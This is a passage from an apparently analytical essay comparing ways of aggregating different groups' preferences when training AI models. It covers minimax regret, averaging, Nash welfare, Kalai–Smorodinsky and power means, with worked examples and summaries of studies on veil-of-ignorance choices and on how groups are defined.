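| Comparison | What A would lose | What B would lose | Answer favoured by the larger loss |
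|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | 3 from getting y | 2 from getting x | x |
| x or z | 7 from getting z | 4 from getting x | x |
| y or z | 4 from getting z | 2 from getting y | y |

If only the size of the loss matters, x wins both its comparisons. Yet minimax regret picks y when it has to pick a single answer. It rejects x because B gets four points less from x than from z, even though switching from x to z would take seven points from A. If z weren't available, B's regret under x would be only 2 and the rule would pick x.

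So a shortfall from one's favourite outcome is at most part of a complaint. It might still be a reasonable measure of how much each side has given up in a compromise. The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of bargaining on the related idea of each party's concession. But someone who wants to justify a model to each group has to show that the alternative the group prefers would have been worse for somebody else, and they can't show that from the regret figure alone.

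### Prejudice and false belief

Suppose that 5% of users wrongly believe that a common vaccine causes infertility and want a model that agrees with them. They prefer the false answer by 4 points, and everyone else prefers the true one by 3. Averaging always gives the true answer. Minimax regret gives the false answer 4/7 of the time, because neither the group's size nor its reasons affect the result.

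Averaging can do worse than minimax regret when the prejudice is common. Suppose 90% of people slightly prefer (by 1 point) an answer that demeans the other 10%, who prefer a respectful answer by 5 points. Averaging then always gives the demeaning answer, while minimax regret gives it a sixth of the time, which is better but still too often.

In a later essay, Harsanyi entirely excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when people would keep these feelings after careful thought. He also replaced the preferences people show with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as well as possible. If the 5% want the truth about vaccines, their true preference is for the accurate answer and their regret from getting it is zero.

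Scanlon likewise distinguishes what a person wants from the interests that others must recognise. Nagel quotes Scanlon's example of someone who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. That person's claim to help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help getting enough to eat, even though he wants the monument more.

Forbidding the false answer, like the rude answer w in the earlier example, would only partly help. The group's benchmark would become the closest permitted answer, perhaps one that hints at a cover-up, and the group would still have some regret when the model answered plainly. Removing the mistaken preference would solve this, but preference data don't include people's reasons. Someone who picks a curt reply to a question about immigration might be prejudiced or just in a hurry.

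Discounting preferences is also dangerous, because a developer could call any unpopular view uninformed. Discounting is safest when independent evidence supports it, such as a checkable factual error or an answer that insults an identifiable group. It matters more under minimax regret than under averaging, because even a rare prejudice can sway the minimax result.

### Should the number of people matter?

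Suppose that one answer leaves 1% of people with a regret of 3 and everyone else with none. A second answer leaves the other 99% with a regret of 2.9 and the 1% with none. If minimax regret has to pick one, it picks the second, which in a population of 1,000 means a total loss of 2,871 points instead of 30. If it can randomise, it gives each answer about half the time, leaving everyone with an average regret of about 1.47. The total loss is then about 1,475, which is still far more than the 30 from the first answer.

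Some philosophers accept that the number of people on each side doesn't matter. John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one person or five others may save either. Nagel found this view hard to believe in some cases, such as a choice between sparing some people a severe hardship and sparing many more people a less severe but still substantial one. He conceded that if numbers matter in such cases, his method of finding the least unacceptable option can't be the whole foundation of a theory of equality.

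The number of people affected does matter within a group, because the group's regret is an average. Nagel makes this point about Rawls's principle, which uses the average expectations of a social class. A group's regret of 3 isn't necessarily any one person's complaint, since it might mean that everyone in the group loses 3, or that half lose 6 and half lose nothing.

At least three rules give weight to the number of people on each side without averaging. The table shows which side's loss each rule would avoid, assuming that the model has to give one answer and that each side has no regret when it gets its way. For the rule based on relevant claims, regret serves as a proxy for the strength of a claim.

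| Rule | Minority of 1% loses 3, or majority loses 2.9 | Minority of 1% loses 3, or majority loses 0.1 | Minority of 0.1% loses 3, or majority loses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Majority's | Majority's | Majority's |
| Minimax regret | Minority's | Minority's | Minority's |
| Relevant claims only | Majority's | Minority's | Minority's |
| Average squared regret | Majority's | Minority's | Majority's |
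| Averaging with regret capped at 2 | Neither answer allowed | Minority's | Minority's |

Many people would let one person die to save a large number from being permanently bedridden, but would not let one person die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims*, explains both judgements with the principle Aggregate Relevant Claims, under which we add up people's claims, weighted by strength, but leave out any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it.

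Voorhoeve decides which claims are too weak by asking whether a person could permissibly put their own claim first. You may use your own resources to save yourself from paraplegia even if they could have saved a stranger's life, but you may not do the same to spare yourself a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, 64% gave this pair of answers, 31% would save the life in both cases, and 4% would let the number of people affected decide both. The respondents were mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that people already interested in the question were probably overrepresented.

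A regret of 2.9 is surely relevant to a regret of 3, so this principle favors the 99%. Its drawback is a sharp threshold. If a claim had to be at least half as strong as its strongest competitor, the 99% would win with a regret of 1.51 each but lose with 1.49. Another problem, which regret shares, is that adding a third option can change the choice between the first two. If somebody has far more at stake in the new option, claims that used to count may become irrelevant. Voorhoeve defends the principle against this objection.

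In most disagreements about a chatbot's style, everyone has a small and roughly similar stake, so nearly all claims would be relevant and the principle would give nearly the same result as averaging. It would protect minorities mainly when they had something serious to lose.

In *Leave No One Undermined*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026) raise each group's regret to a power α and minimise the average across the population. With α = 1, the rule is ordinary averaging. Larger values give more weight to large regrets, and as α grows without limit, the rule approaches minimax regret.

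Their example is a German mentoring programme that helped disadvantaged teenagers but harmed those from better-off families. They suppose the policymaker can't use family background to decide who gets a mentor, and can only choose what share of all teenagers get one. They measure regret as the loss on an index of job prospects.

| Share treated | Disadvantaged group's regret | Better-off group's regret | Average regret | Best when |
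|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | α = 1 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | α = 2 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | α = 3 |

These figures imply that minimax regret would treat about 75%, giving both groups a regret of roughly 0.17. The example shows that the group with the largest regret needn't be the disadvantaged one. Any α above 1 takes mentors away from teenagers who need them in order to limit the harm to better-off teenagers.

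When regret is squared (α = 2), a group that makes up 1% of people outweighs the other 99% only if its regret is about ten times as large. For the smaller group's regret of 3 to outweigh a regret of 2.9 in the larger group, α would have to be at least 136. Squaring gives up absolute protection against large losses, because enough tiny losses can always outweigh a large one. A regret of 0.1 outweighs a regret of 3 once it affects more than 900 times as many people. Squaring also makes mistakes about the unit of reward matter more, since doubling one group's rewards multiplies its squared regret by four.

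A developer could cap each group's regret and maximise average reward within that limit. In the worked example, with a cap of 3, the best policy gives x and y half the time each. B's regret is then 3 and A's is 1.5. The average reward is 13.85, compared with 14.6 under averaging and 13.4 under minimax regret. A cap of 4 has no effect, and no policy can satisfy a cap below 2.4.

While a small group's regret is below the cap, the group has only the protection that averaging offers. Once its regret reaches the cap, group size no longer matters, so the policy may impose a large total loss to reduce that group's regret slightly. Someone must also decide where to set the cap, although a developer can at least publish it and ask the groups whether they find it acceptable.

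### What do people choose behind a veil of ignorance?

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested Rawls's thought experiment on people. They recruited 2,508 participants for five online studies, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three bots and an AI assistant, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the densest fields. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, and the others chose afterwards.

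In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the principle of helping the disadvantaged, with odds ratios of 9.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. The two largest come from small studies and are very uncertain. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50% chance of choosing that principle to 72%.

Many participants also kept their choice when it no longer benefited them. In the second study, Weidinger and colleagues reassigned participants to new fields and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now have gained by switching, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the informed group. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and no longer benefited from it, the figures were 29% and 33%.

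The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer had a statistically significant effect on the choice. With only 235 recruits, the study could have missed a modest effect. But the result raises the possibility that the word "disadvantaged" accounted for part of the earlier results.

Weidinger and colleagues attribute the choices more to concern for fairness than to fear of risk. In the first study, mentions of fairness explained 51% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, and attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness.

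None of the studies offered minimax regret as an option, and their results may count against it. The assistant could collect more trees in a dense field, so a well-placed player probably lost more by going without help than a badly placed one did. Of the two principles offered, minimax regret would then favour the one that gave the larger harvest, which the veil made people less likely to choose.

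The game also lacked the kind of disagreement that makes AI training hard. Everybody wanted trees and could see who had the fewest, whereas annotators want different answers and their choices don't show who is worst off. The participants all lived in the UK, and the researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they would like to see the experiment repeated in other cultures and with other uses of AI.

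A wider choice of principles might also change the result. In earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues, people supported guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the rest. Weidinger and colleagues cite these experiments and suggest testing similar principles for AI. A guaranteed minimum limits how badly off anyone can be, whereas a cap on regret limits how much anyone can lose compared with their best outcome, so support for one wouldn't establish support for the other.

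## How does the rule compare with Nash welfare and other bargaining solutions?

Minimax regret is one of several bargaining rules that economists have proposed for dividing the benefits of an agreement. Unlike most of the others, it doesn't require a baseline, which specifies what each group would get without the agreement. But it can leave a group worse off than it was under the old model, and the answer the model gives can depend on an alternative it never gives. Nash welfare avoids both problems, but the result depends heavily on the baseline.

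### Groups as bargainers

In a bargaining problem, several parties must settle on one outcome. Each party k has a baseline d_k, which is what it gets if talks fail, and an ideal u_k*, which is the most it could get if it alone decided. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats groups that share one predictive model as the parties and matches several training rules with known bargaining solutions. For a chatbot, the obvious baseline is a group's reward under the reference model, and the ideal is its reward under the policy that is best for that group.

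The bargaining solutions are useful here as precise accounts of a fair compromise rather than as predictions of an actual agreement, because annotators don't negotiate and none of them can veto a model.

In the worked example, group A values answers x, y and z at 20, 17 and 13, and group B values them at 2, 4 and 6. The scores in the table use a baseline of 0 for both groups.

| Rule | Name in bargaining theory | What it does | x | y | z | Choice |
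|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin gain | Egalitarian | maximises min_k (u_k − d_k) | 2 | 4 | 6 | z |
| Nash welfare | Nash | maximises the product of all (u_k − d_k) | 40 | 68 | 78 | z |
| Population-weighted Nash welfare | Weighted Nash | the same, with each gain raised to the power of the group's population share | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.3 | y |
| Relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | maximises min_k (u_k − d_k) ÷ (u_k* − d_k) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.65 | y |
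| Minimax regret | Equal loss | minimises max_k (u_k* − u_k) | 4 | 3 | 7 | y |

Youngsub Chun described the equal-loss solution in 1988. It is the limit, as p grows, of a family of rules that Po-Lung Yu proposed in 1973, which minimise (Σ_k (u_k* − u_k)^p)^(1/p). Yu's rules match Kitagawa and colleagues' powers of regret, with p in place of α and equal weights for the groups.

John Nash's 1950 solution selects the option with the largest product of the groups' gains, so it compares percentage changes. Moving from y to z raises B's gain by 50% and lowers A's by 24%. The product rises, because 1.5 × 0.76 is more than 1, so the solution selects z. If each gain is raised to the power of its group's size, A's percentage loss counts for more and the solution selects y.

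The solution Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 favors y over z because y gives A 85% of its possible gain and B 67%, while z gives A only 65%. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier reached nearly the same rule by looking at what each party gives up. His principle of "minimax relative concession" minimizes the largest relative concession, defined as (u_k* − u_k) ÷ (u_k* − d_k), or one minus the party's relative improvement. The numerator is the group's regret, so the rule is minimax regret with each regret divided by what the group stood to gain.

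Gauthier also bars each party from claiming an outcome that would leave the others below their baselines, because the others would walk away. This limit would help with the problem of expensive tastes, where a rude answer worth 25 to A and −10 to B raised A's regret for every other answer. If the baseline is 0 and only single answers are allowed, the rude answer can't count towards A's ideal, and minimax regret picks y again.

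If the model may randomise, Nash welfare still chooses z every time, and the population-weighted version still chooses y. Relative improvement chooses y 66% of the time and z 34%, which gives each group 78% of its possible gain. The regret rule mixes 20% x and 80% y, which gives A 88% of its possible gain and B 60%. Both groups fall 2.4 points short, but this is a larger share of B's possible gain because B had much less to gain.

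### Which changes should make no difference?

Bargaining theorists compare rules by checking which conditions, called axioms, each rule meets. Han and colleagues suggest that a developer first decide which axioms matter in the case at hand and then adopt the rule that meets them. The table assumes that the developer could use the baseline policy and that any change of scale also applies to the baseline.

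| | Averaging | Maximin gain | Nash welfare | Relative improvement | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without a baseline | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ignores a change of scale in one group's rewards | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignores added answers that it doesn't pick | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Never leaves a group below its baseline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignores the splitting of one group into two identical ones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

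Minimax regret does poorly on this list. Failing a condition matters less if the condition itself is doubtful, and scale invariance (the second row) is the most doubtful.

A scale-invariant rule is appealing because it doesn't need a common unit for comparing groups, and the consistency of people's choices is a doubtful one. But such a rule also discards any real difference in how much the groups have at stake.

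Suppose again that A prefers x to y 90% of the time and B prefers y to x 60% of the time, and set each group's baseline at its less preferred answer. Minimax regret gives x 84% of the time. Relative improvement and Nash welfare both give x half the time, and would still do so even if B were almost indifferent.

In a choice like this, population-weighted Nash welfare instead gives each answer in proportion to the size of the group that prefers it. In the earlier vaccine example, 5% of users wanted a false answer, and minimax regret gave it 57% of the time. Relative improvement and unweighted Nash welfare would give it 50% of the time, and population-weighted Nash welfare 5%. Even 5% is too often for a false answer, but a proportional split is a reasonable compromise for an ordinary difference of taste.

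Scale invariance stops a group from gaining influence by making all its preferences look stronger, but a group can still gain by misreporting how much it likes the compromise. If B pretended that y was worth 2 instead of 4, y's lowest relative improvement would fall to 0.33, and the rule would pick B's favourite, z. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites later work which found that welfare-based training, including the paper's own method (discussed below), doesn't always reward honesty.

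### Can an answer the model never gives change the choice?

Suppose the developer adds a very cautious answer, v, that only tells the user to see a professional. A values it at 0 and B values it at 12.

| Answer | Average | Lowest reward | Product of gains | Lowest relative improvement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 14.6 | 2 | 40 | 0.17 | 10 |
| y | 13.1 | 4 | 68 | 0.33 | 8 |
| z | 10.9 | 6 | 78 | 0.50 | 7 |
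| v | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

None of the rules picks v. Averaging, maximin and Nash welfare choose what they chose before. Relative improvement and minimax regret switch from y to z, because adding v doubles B's ideal from 6 to 12.

Randomising doesn't rescue minimax regret. Its mixture moves from 20% x and 80% y to 17% y and 83% z, without using v at all. (Relative improvement would now use v, about 13% of the time, so in that case the added answer is at least one that some users get.)

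These rules violate a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The mathematician John Milnor examined it in 1954 for choices under uncertainty. Minimax regret meets a weaker version, in which an added option can't change the result unless it beats every existing option in at least one state of the world. For groups, an added answer can't change the result unless it becomes some group's new favourite. Adding another paraphrase of y therefore has no effect, although near-duplicates can distort the Borda ranking that ordinary training produces.

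Milnor also showed why the full condition is hard to meet. A rule must average with equal weights if it ignores added options, ignores any constant added to the payoffs in one state, and meets a few milder conditions, such as treating all states alike. Shirali and colleagues argue similarly for averaging across groups. Rules that avoid their conclusion measure rewards from a reference point, which is the group's favourite answer for minimax regret and the baseline for Nash welfare.

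Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If one state's payoffs are always lower than the rest, a rule that ignores that state can also satisfy the axioms. In the original example, B's highest reward is 6 and A's lowest is 13, so the axioms would allow a rule that ignores B altogether. Puppe and Schlag's result for minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way.

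Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats sensitivity to added options as a sign of being unsure of the probabilities. Someone with settled probabilities could choose the option with the best average, and adding options they didn't want wouldn't change their choice. When the rule is applied to groups, the groups' weights take the place of the probabilities. The original regret mixture also had the best average for a population of 40% A and 60% B. Adding v changes the implied population to 33% A and 67% B. This change is a defect if each group should have a fixed weight, but not if the weights should depend on what each group has to give up.

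The objection sounds especially damaging for AI models because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the set of possible answers is effectively unbounded, so there is always another answer that could play the role of v. It is damaging when a developer works from a short list of sampled answers to each prompt, because B's treatment then depends on whether v happens to be in the sample. Someone who wanted to help B could also add v to the list deliberately.

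This matters less when the developer compares whole policies. A policy can produce any text, so v was available from the start. The drift penalty also limits v's influence. A group's ideal after the penalty is β × log(average of e^(reward ÷ β) over the reference model's answers). If β is 1 and the reference model gives x, y and z equally often, B's ideal is 5.04. If the reference model also gives v once in a million answers, B's ideal rises by only 0.001. It rises by 0.7 if v appears once in a thousand answers, and by 2.4 if v appears once in a hundred. So only answers that users might plausibly have met make much difference.

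The bigger worry is estimating B's ideal. The developer must search for the answers that B's reward model scores highest, and the model is often most wrong about those answers. Overestimating the ideal's reward raises B's calculated regret for every other answer. Relative improvement has the same weakness, while Nash welfare needs accurate rewards only for the baseline and for policies that might be chosen.

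### Can a group end up worse off than before?

Minimax regret can leave a group below its baseline, even in the worked example. If the reference model gives x, y and z equally often, A starts at 16.7 and B at 4. The regret mixture raises A to 17.6 and lowers B to 3.6.

Han and colleagues found a much larger effect when they used age to predict the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota, with data from the 2018 American Community Survey. Their baseline was a model that predicts the same income for everybody. Using age could reduce prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so its predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline's. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gave both groups 57%.

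If white workers could gain at most 1 unit over the baseline and non-white workers at most 10, minimax regret leaves white workers 1.74 units short of their ideal and non-white workers 1.8 units short. These losses are about equal, as the rule is designed to make them, but white workers end up 0.74 units below the baseline. Minimax regret harms a group whenever the group's regret is larger than the most it could have gained.

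This is not obviously a failure of the rule, although Han and colleagues present it as one. Prediction error has the same unit for both groups, so one group's loss can be compared with the other's gain. Compared with the 57% solution, minimax regret raises prediction error by 1.3 units for white workers and lowers it by 2.5 for non-white workers. Someone who wants to minimize the total error of two equally important groups would therefore prefer minimax regret. The case against the rule is stronger when the units aren't comparable, as with preference data, or when people have a reasonable claim to keep what they already have.

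The maximin rule for relative improvement can't cause this kind of harm. The baseline policy gives every group a relative improvement of 0, so a policy that maximises the lowest relative improvement can't leave any group below 0. Developers can always keep the reference model, so the guarantee would also hold for chatbots if developers knew each group's true rewards.

To find out how common unequal stakes are, Han and colleagues repeated the income exercise in 400 cases, combining 50 states, two ways of dividing workers (by sex and by race) and four predictors. The ratio of the two groups' possible improvements ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of cases, and one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other in 26%. The stakes were most unequal in the race comparisons. When the predictor was head-of-household status, one group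 had more than twice as much to gain in 43 of the 50 states.

North Dakota is the most extreme state for race and age, so it isn't typical. Using all four predictors together also brought the groups closer, with a ratio for race of 0.32 in North Dakota and 1.14 in California. But milder ratios can still leave one group worse off. In North Dakota, education was about three times as useful for predicting women's incomes as men's, and minimax regret gave women 58% of their possible improvement and men −28% of theirs. Annotators may differ by as much or more; the stakes of the 90% and 60% groups above differ more than fivefold.

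This protection favours whoever the reference model already favoured. Suppose that the reference model always gives x. Any change that helps B then takes something from A, so a rule that forbids harm has to keep x, and B stays at 2. Minimax regret would still choose its usual mixture. Han and colleagues recommend a trivial baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and warn against using a model that already embodies a compromise between groups, but it's hard to say what a trivial baseline would be for a chatbot. A reference model already favours some views, and the finding that models seldom offer answers with traditional values suggests that a no-harm rule might leave people who hold those values poorly served.

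A developer could also keep minimax regret but forbid policies that leave any group worse off than under the reference model. When the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the restricted rule selects y, and the worst-group regret rises from 2.4 to 3.

Relative improvement is hard to estimate when a group has little to gain, because the formula divides by the possible gain. Han and colleagues' error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest possible gain of any group and to the square root of the amount of data. If that gain is ten times smaller, the same guarantee takes about a hundred times as much data. The estimate for a nearly indifferent group could be mostly noise, and the rule might still let that group decide the outcome.

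### Ties and better models

Because minimax regret compares answers only by their largest regret, it can pick one even when another would be better for some groups and no worse for the rest. Suppose one answer leaves three groups with regrets of 3, 2 and 2, and another leaves them with 3, 2 and 0. The second is better for the third group, but the rule allows either because both have a largest regret of 3. The rule never picks an answer when another would be better for every group, but because it allows cases like this one, economists call it only weakly Pareto optimal.

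The usual fix is leximin, in which the developer compares the largest regrets first, then the second largest if those are equal, and so on. Leximin selects the second answer here. The maximin version of relative improvement needs the same fix when there are three or more groups. Han and colleagues note that the computation becomes harder as the number of groups grows and leave efficient algorithms to others.

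Such ties may be rare in practice. Han and colleagues prove that they can't occur when the loss is strictly convex, because a model halfway between the two tied ones would be better for every group than the worse of the two. Including the drift penalty in every group's reward also rules out ties in theory, because an equal mixture of two different policies has a smaller penalty than the two policies have on average.

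Another test is how each rule responds when new training makes better answers possible. Suppose gains are measured from a baseline of 0, and the model can give A's favourite answer (worth 100 to A and 0 to B), B's favourite (0 and 100), or a compromise worth 75 to each. A better model adds an answer worth 100 to A and 70 to B. Nash welfare switches from the compromise to this answer, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so B loses 5 points even though the model improved. Minimax regret and relative improvement keep the compromise if they must pick a single answer. If they can randomise, they mix the new answer with B's favourite, and both groups get about 77 on average.

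Kalai and Smorodinsky based their solution on a condition of this kind, individual monotonicity, which replaces the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that no solution can meet all four of their conditions with three or more parties, though the leximin version meets a weakened set. The equal-loss form of minimax regret guarantees that new options never hurt a group as long as no group's ideal changes. If one group's ideal does change, another group can lose, as A did when v appeared.

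Nash welfare's switch is easy to defend, since A gains 25 points and B loses only 5. But a company that released the better model might find it hard to explain to B why the answers B gets had become worse.

### Training with Nash welfare and power means

Averaging, Nash welfare and maximin belong to one family, the power means. For groups with positive rewards u_1 to u_K, the power mean is

(average of u_k^p)^(1/p)

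With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the Kth root of the Nash product, and as p approaches negative infinity, it becomes the lowest reward. The table shows what the family picks in the worked example.

| p | Equal weight for each group | Weight by population (70% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (averaging) | x | x |
| 0.5 | y | x |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | z | y |
| −1 | z | z |
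| No lower limit (maximin reward) | z | z |

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) says that methods of this kind depend strongly on the chosen welfare function. An example with only three answers to choose from is enough to confirm this.

The policy that Nash welfare picks depends strongly on the zero point from which each group's gains are measured. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every group's reward, large enough to keep all rewards positive, and acknowledge that the choice of constant may change which policy wins. In the worked example, unweighted Nash welfare picks z if the constant is below 5, y if it is between 5 and 28, and x if it is above 28. When the constant is large, losing a given number of points is almost the same percentage loss for every group, so maximizing the product of rewards is nearly the same as maximizing their sum. Measuring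 gains from the reference model would at least tie the zero point to an actual model's rewards.

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows which group supplied each comparison. Like SharedRep-RLHF, their method learns shared features and separate weights for each group. It then works out a range of plausible rewards for each group and picks the policy whose Nash welfare is highest under the least favourable rewards in those ranges. This stops the policy from relying on rewards for which there is little evidence. The same procedure works for averaging and maximin, and they prove an error bound of the same order for all three rules, so a developer can choose between them on fairness alone.

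Zhong and colleagues motivate the method with three answers worth 1, ½ and 0 to half the population and 0, ½ and 1 to the other half. Pooled comparisons don't distinguish between these answers, while Nash welfare selects the middle one. But a coin toss between the two extreme answers would also give each half an average of ½, so the middle answer comes out ahead only because this part of their theory doesn't allow randomising.

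In a simulation with 24 groups and 729 possible policies, the method came closer to the best achievable Nash welfare than two kinds of pooled training did, and more data didn't close the gap. It also beat pooling on average reward and on the lowest reward. None of the methods it was compared with applied averaging or maximin to the same separately learned rewards, so the advantage may come entirely from learning each group's rewards separately. The simulation didn't involve a language model.

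Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, trained language models, though most of their tests balanced objectives rather than groups of people. Optimizing a weighted average of objectives takes little compute, because a developer can combine the models already trained for each one. Other power means can't be optimized this way. Xiong and Singh therefore define a target set containing all reward combinations whose power mean is high enough. In each round, they measure the current model's rewards, find the nearest point in the target set and use the direction towards it as the weights for the next weighted average.

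With Llama 2 7B, seven rounds of this and p = 0.5, their models got closer to the target than three rival methods in nine of ten tests on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.335 against 0.337. They also report better results than MaxMin-RLHF when the goal is the highest minimum reward, but in their figures each method wins once. On harmlessness and helpfulness, their lowest reward was 0.03 and MaxMin-RLHF's was −0.14. On harmlessness and humour, theirs was 1.10 and MaxMin-RLHF's was 1.15.

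Power means are easier to justify when the quantity has a natural zero. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide whose preferences human annotators should label when an AI model guesses the rest. It scores each person from 0 to 1 by how accurately the labels represent that person's choices, so a score means the same thing for everyone. With the paper's setting of p = −5, a small improvement for someone at 0.7 counts 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.8. The paper also doubles the weight of a chosen tenth of the people.

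Replacing 20% of the AI-generated labels with true ones in this way recovered 75% to 86% of the average accuracy lost by training only on AI-generated labels. The people were simulated personas with synthetic preferences. Real annotators contradict themselves, so their labels would probably recover less of it.

### A product rule in use

Polis, an online tool that people in Taiwan have used to look for common ground on issues such as ride-hailing, ranks statements by a measure very like Nash welfare. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software groups participants who vote alike. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees, as (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2), and multiplies the shares together to get a score called "group-informed consensus".

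Suppose 90% of participants are in one group and 10% in another. If 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.29. A statement that 60% of each group agrees with scores 0.36 and ranks higher, even though its overall support is 60% rather than 89%. The score doesn't require choosing a baseline, because a share of zero means that nobody agrees.

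The result depends on how many groups the software finds. If it divided the large group into two halves with identical opinions, the first statement would score 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.27 and the second 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22, so the order would reverse. Similarly, splitting A in two in the worked example changes the option with the highest unweighted Nash welfare from z to y. Exponents that match population shares would prevent this, but they would also remove the small group's extra influence. Minimax regret gives small groups that influence and is unaffected by splitting a group into identical halves, because both halves have the same regrets as the original group and the maximum stays the same.

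## Who counts as a group?

A model's worst-group regret depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If everybody belongs to one group, the rule minimises average regret. If each person is a group of one, it minimises the largest regret of any individual, even if that makes many other people worse off. Choosing a division between these extremes is as much a moral decision as choosing the rule.

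### What does merging groups hide?

For any given model, a merged group's regret is at most the mean of its subgroups' regrets, weighted by their shares of the merged group. Here w_j is subgroup j's share of the merged group M, and π_M* is the policy that is best for M as a whole.

1. M's reward is the weighted mean of its subgroups' rewards, so u_M(π) = Σ w_j u_j(π) for every policy π.
2. No subgroup gets more from π_M* than from its own best policy, so u_M(π_M*) ≤ Σ w_j u_j(π_j*).
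3. Subtracting the first line from the second gives R_M(π) ≤ Σ w_j R_j(π).

A weighted mean can't exceed its largest term, so merging groups never raises the worst-group regret and splitting them never lowers it. (The same steps work if every group's reward includes the drift penalty.)

In the worked example, merging A (70%) and B (30%) gives these figures:

| Answer | A's regret | B's regret | Weighted mean | Merged group's regret |
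|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| y | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| z | 7 | 0 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

Answer x has zero regret for the merged group, although B loses 4 points. For every answer, the merged group's regret is 1.2 below the weighted mean of A's and B's regrets. People lose that 1.2 on average because A and B have to share one answer, and merging the groups leaves this loss out.

Checking one trait at a time can also miss a badly served group. Suppose that a quarter of users are over 65, a quarter read English as a second language, and 5% are both. Those 5% prefer a simplified answer by 6 points, and everyone else prefers the standard answer by 2. One in five of the over-65s belongs to the 5%, so the over-65s as a whole prefer the standard answer by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 points. The same is true of second-language readers. A developer who checks age groups and language groups separately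 will find that the standard answer has zero regret for every group.

If the developer makes the 5% a separate group, minimax regret gives the standard answer only a quarter of the time. Everyone then has a regret of 1.5. The 5% do much better than before, but the population's average regret rises from 0.3 to 1.5. Someone has to decide whether the 5%'s claim justifies that increase, and listing them as a group largely makes that decision.

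Listing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Eight traits with two values each make 256 combinations, so a dataset with 1,500 participants, like PRISM, would have about six people in each.

### Demographic, latent and self-chosen groups

Defining groups by demographics requires personal information. *Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses annotators' gender, race, education, politics, age, parental status and religiosity. This leaves out people who won't disclose such things to a company and people whose relevant trait isn't on the form. But because the groups have names, outsiders can check how a model treats them, and members can object.

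Defining groups by demographic traits risks stereotyping. These traits explain little of the variation in people's judgements, so a group's average preference describes most of its members poorly. If 60% of a group wants short answers and 40% wants long ones, shortening answers for the whole group makes them worse for the 40%.

Finding latent groups requires only a record of which choices came from the same person. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used anonymous ID numbers to measure how often each pair of annotators agreed on texts both had labelled, then clustered annotators who agreed. For each of 15 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, they trained one model per cluster and compared a vote among these models with a vote among models of individual annotators. The cluster models' vote did better in 11 datasets.

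That is weak evidence that clustering protects minorities, because Belay and colleagues scored the predictions against the majority's label. They also set the number of clusters by how many people had labelled each text, usually three, which is unrelated to how many points of view exist.

The number of groups can matter a great deal. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a fixed number of types but acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum. Suppose that people's ideal level of caution is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that each person loses the square of their distance from the model's level, and that the model sits at 0.5. If an algorithm cuts the population into equal intervals, the worst-group regret is:

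| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | One per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group regret | 0 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Two developers could therefore report very different figures for the same model and the same users.

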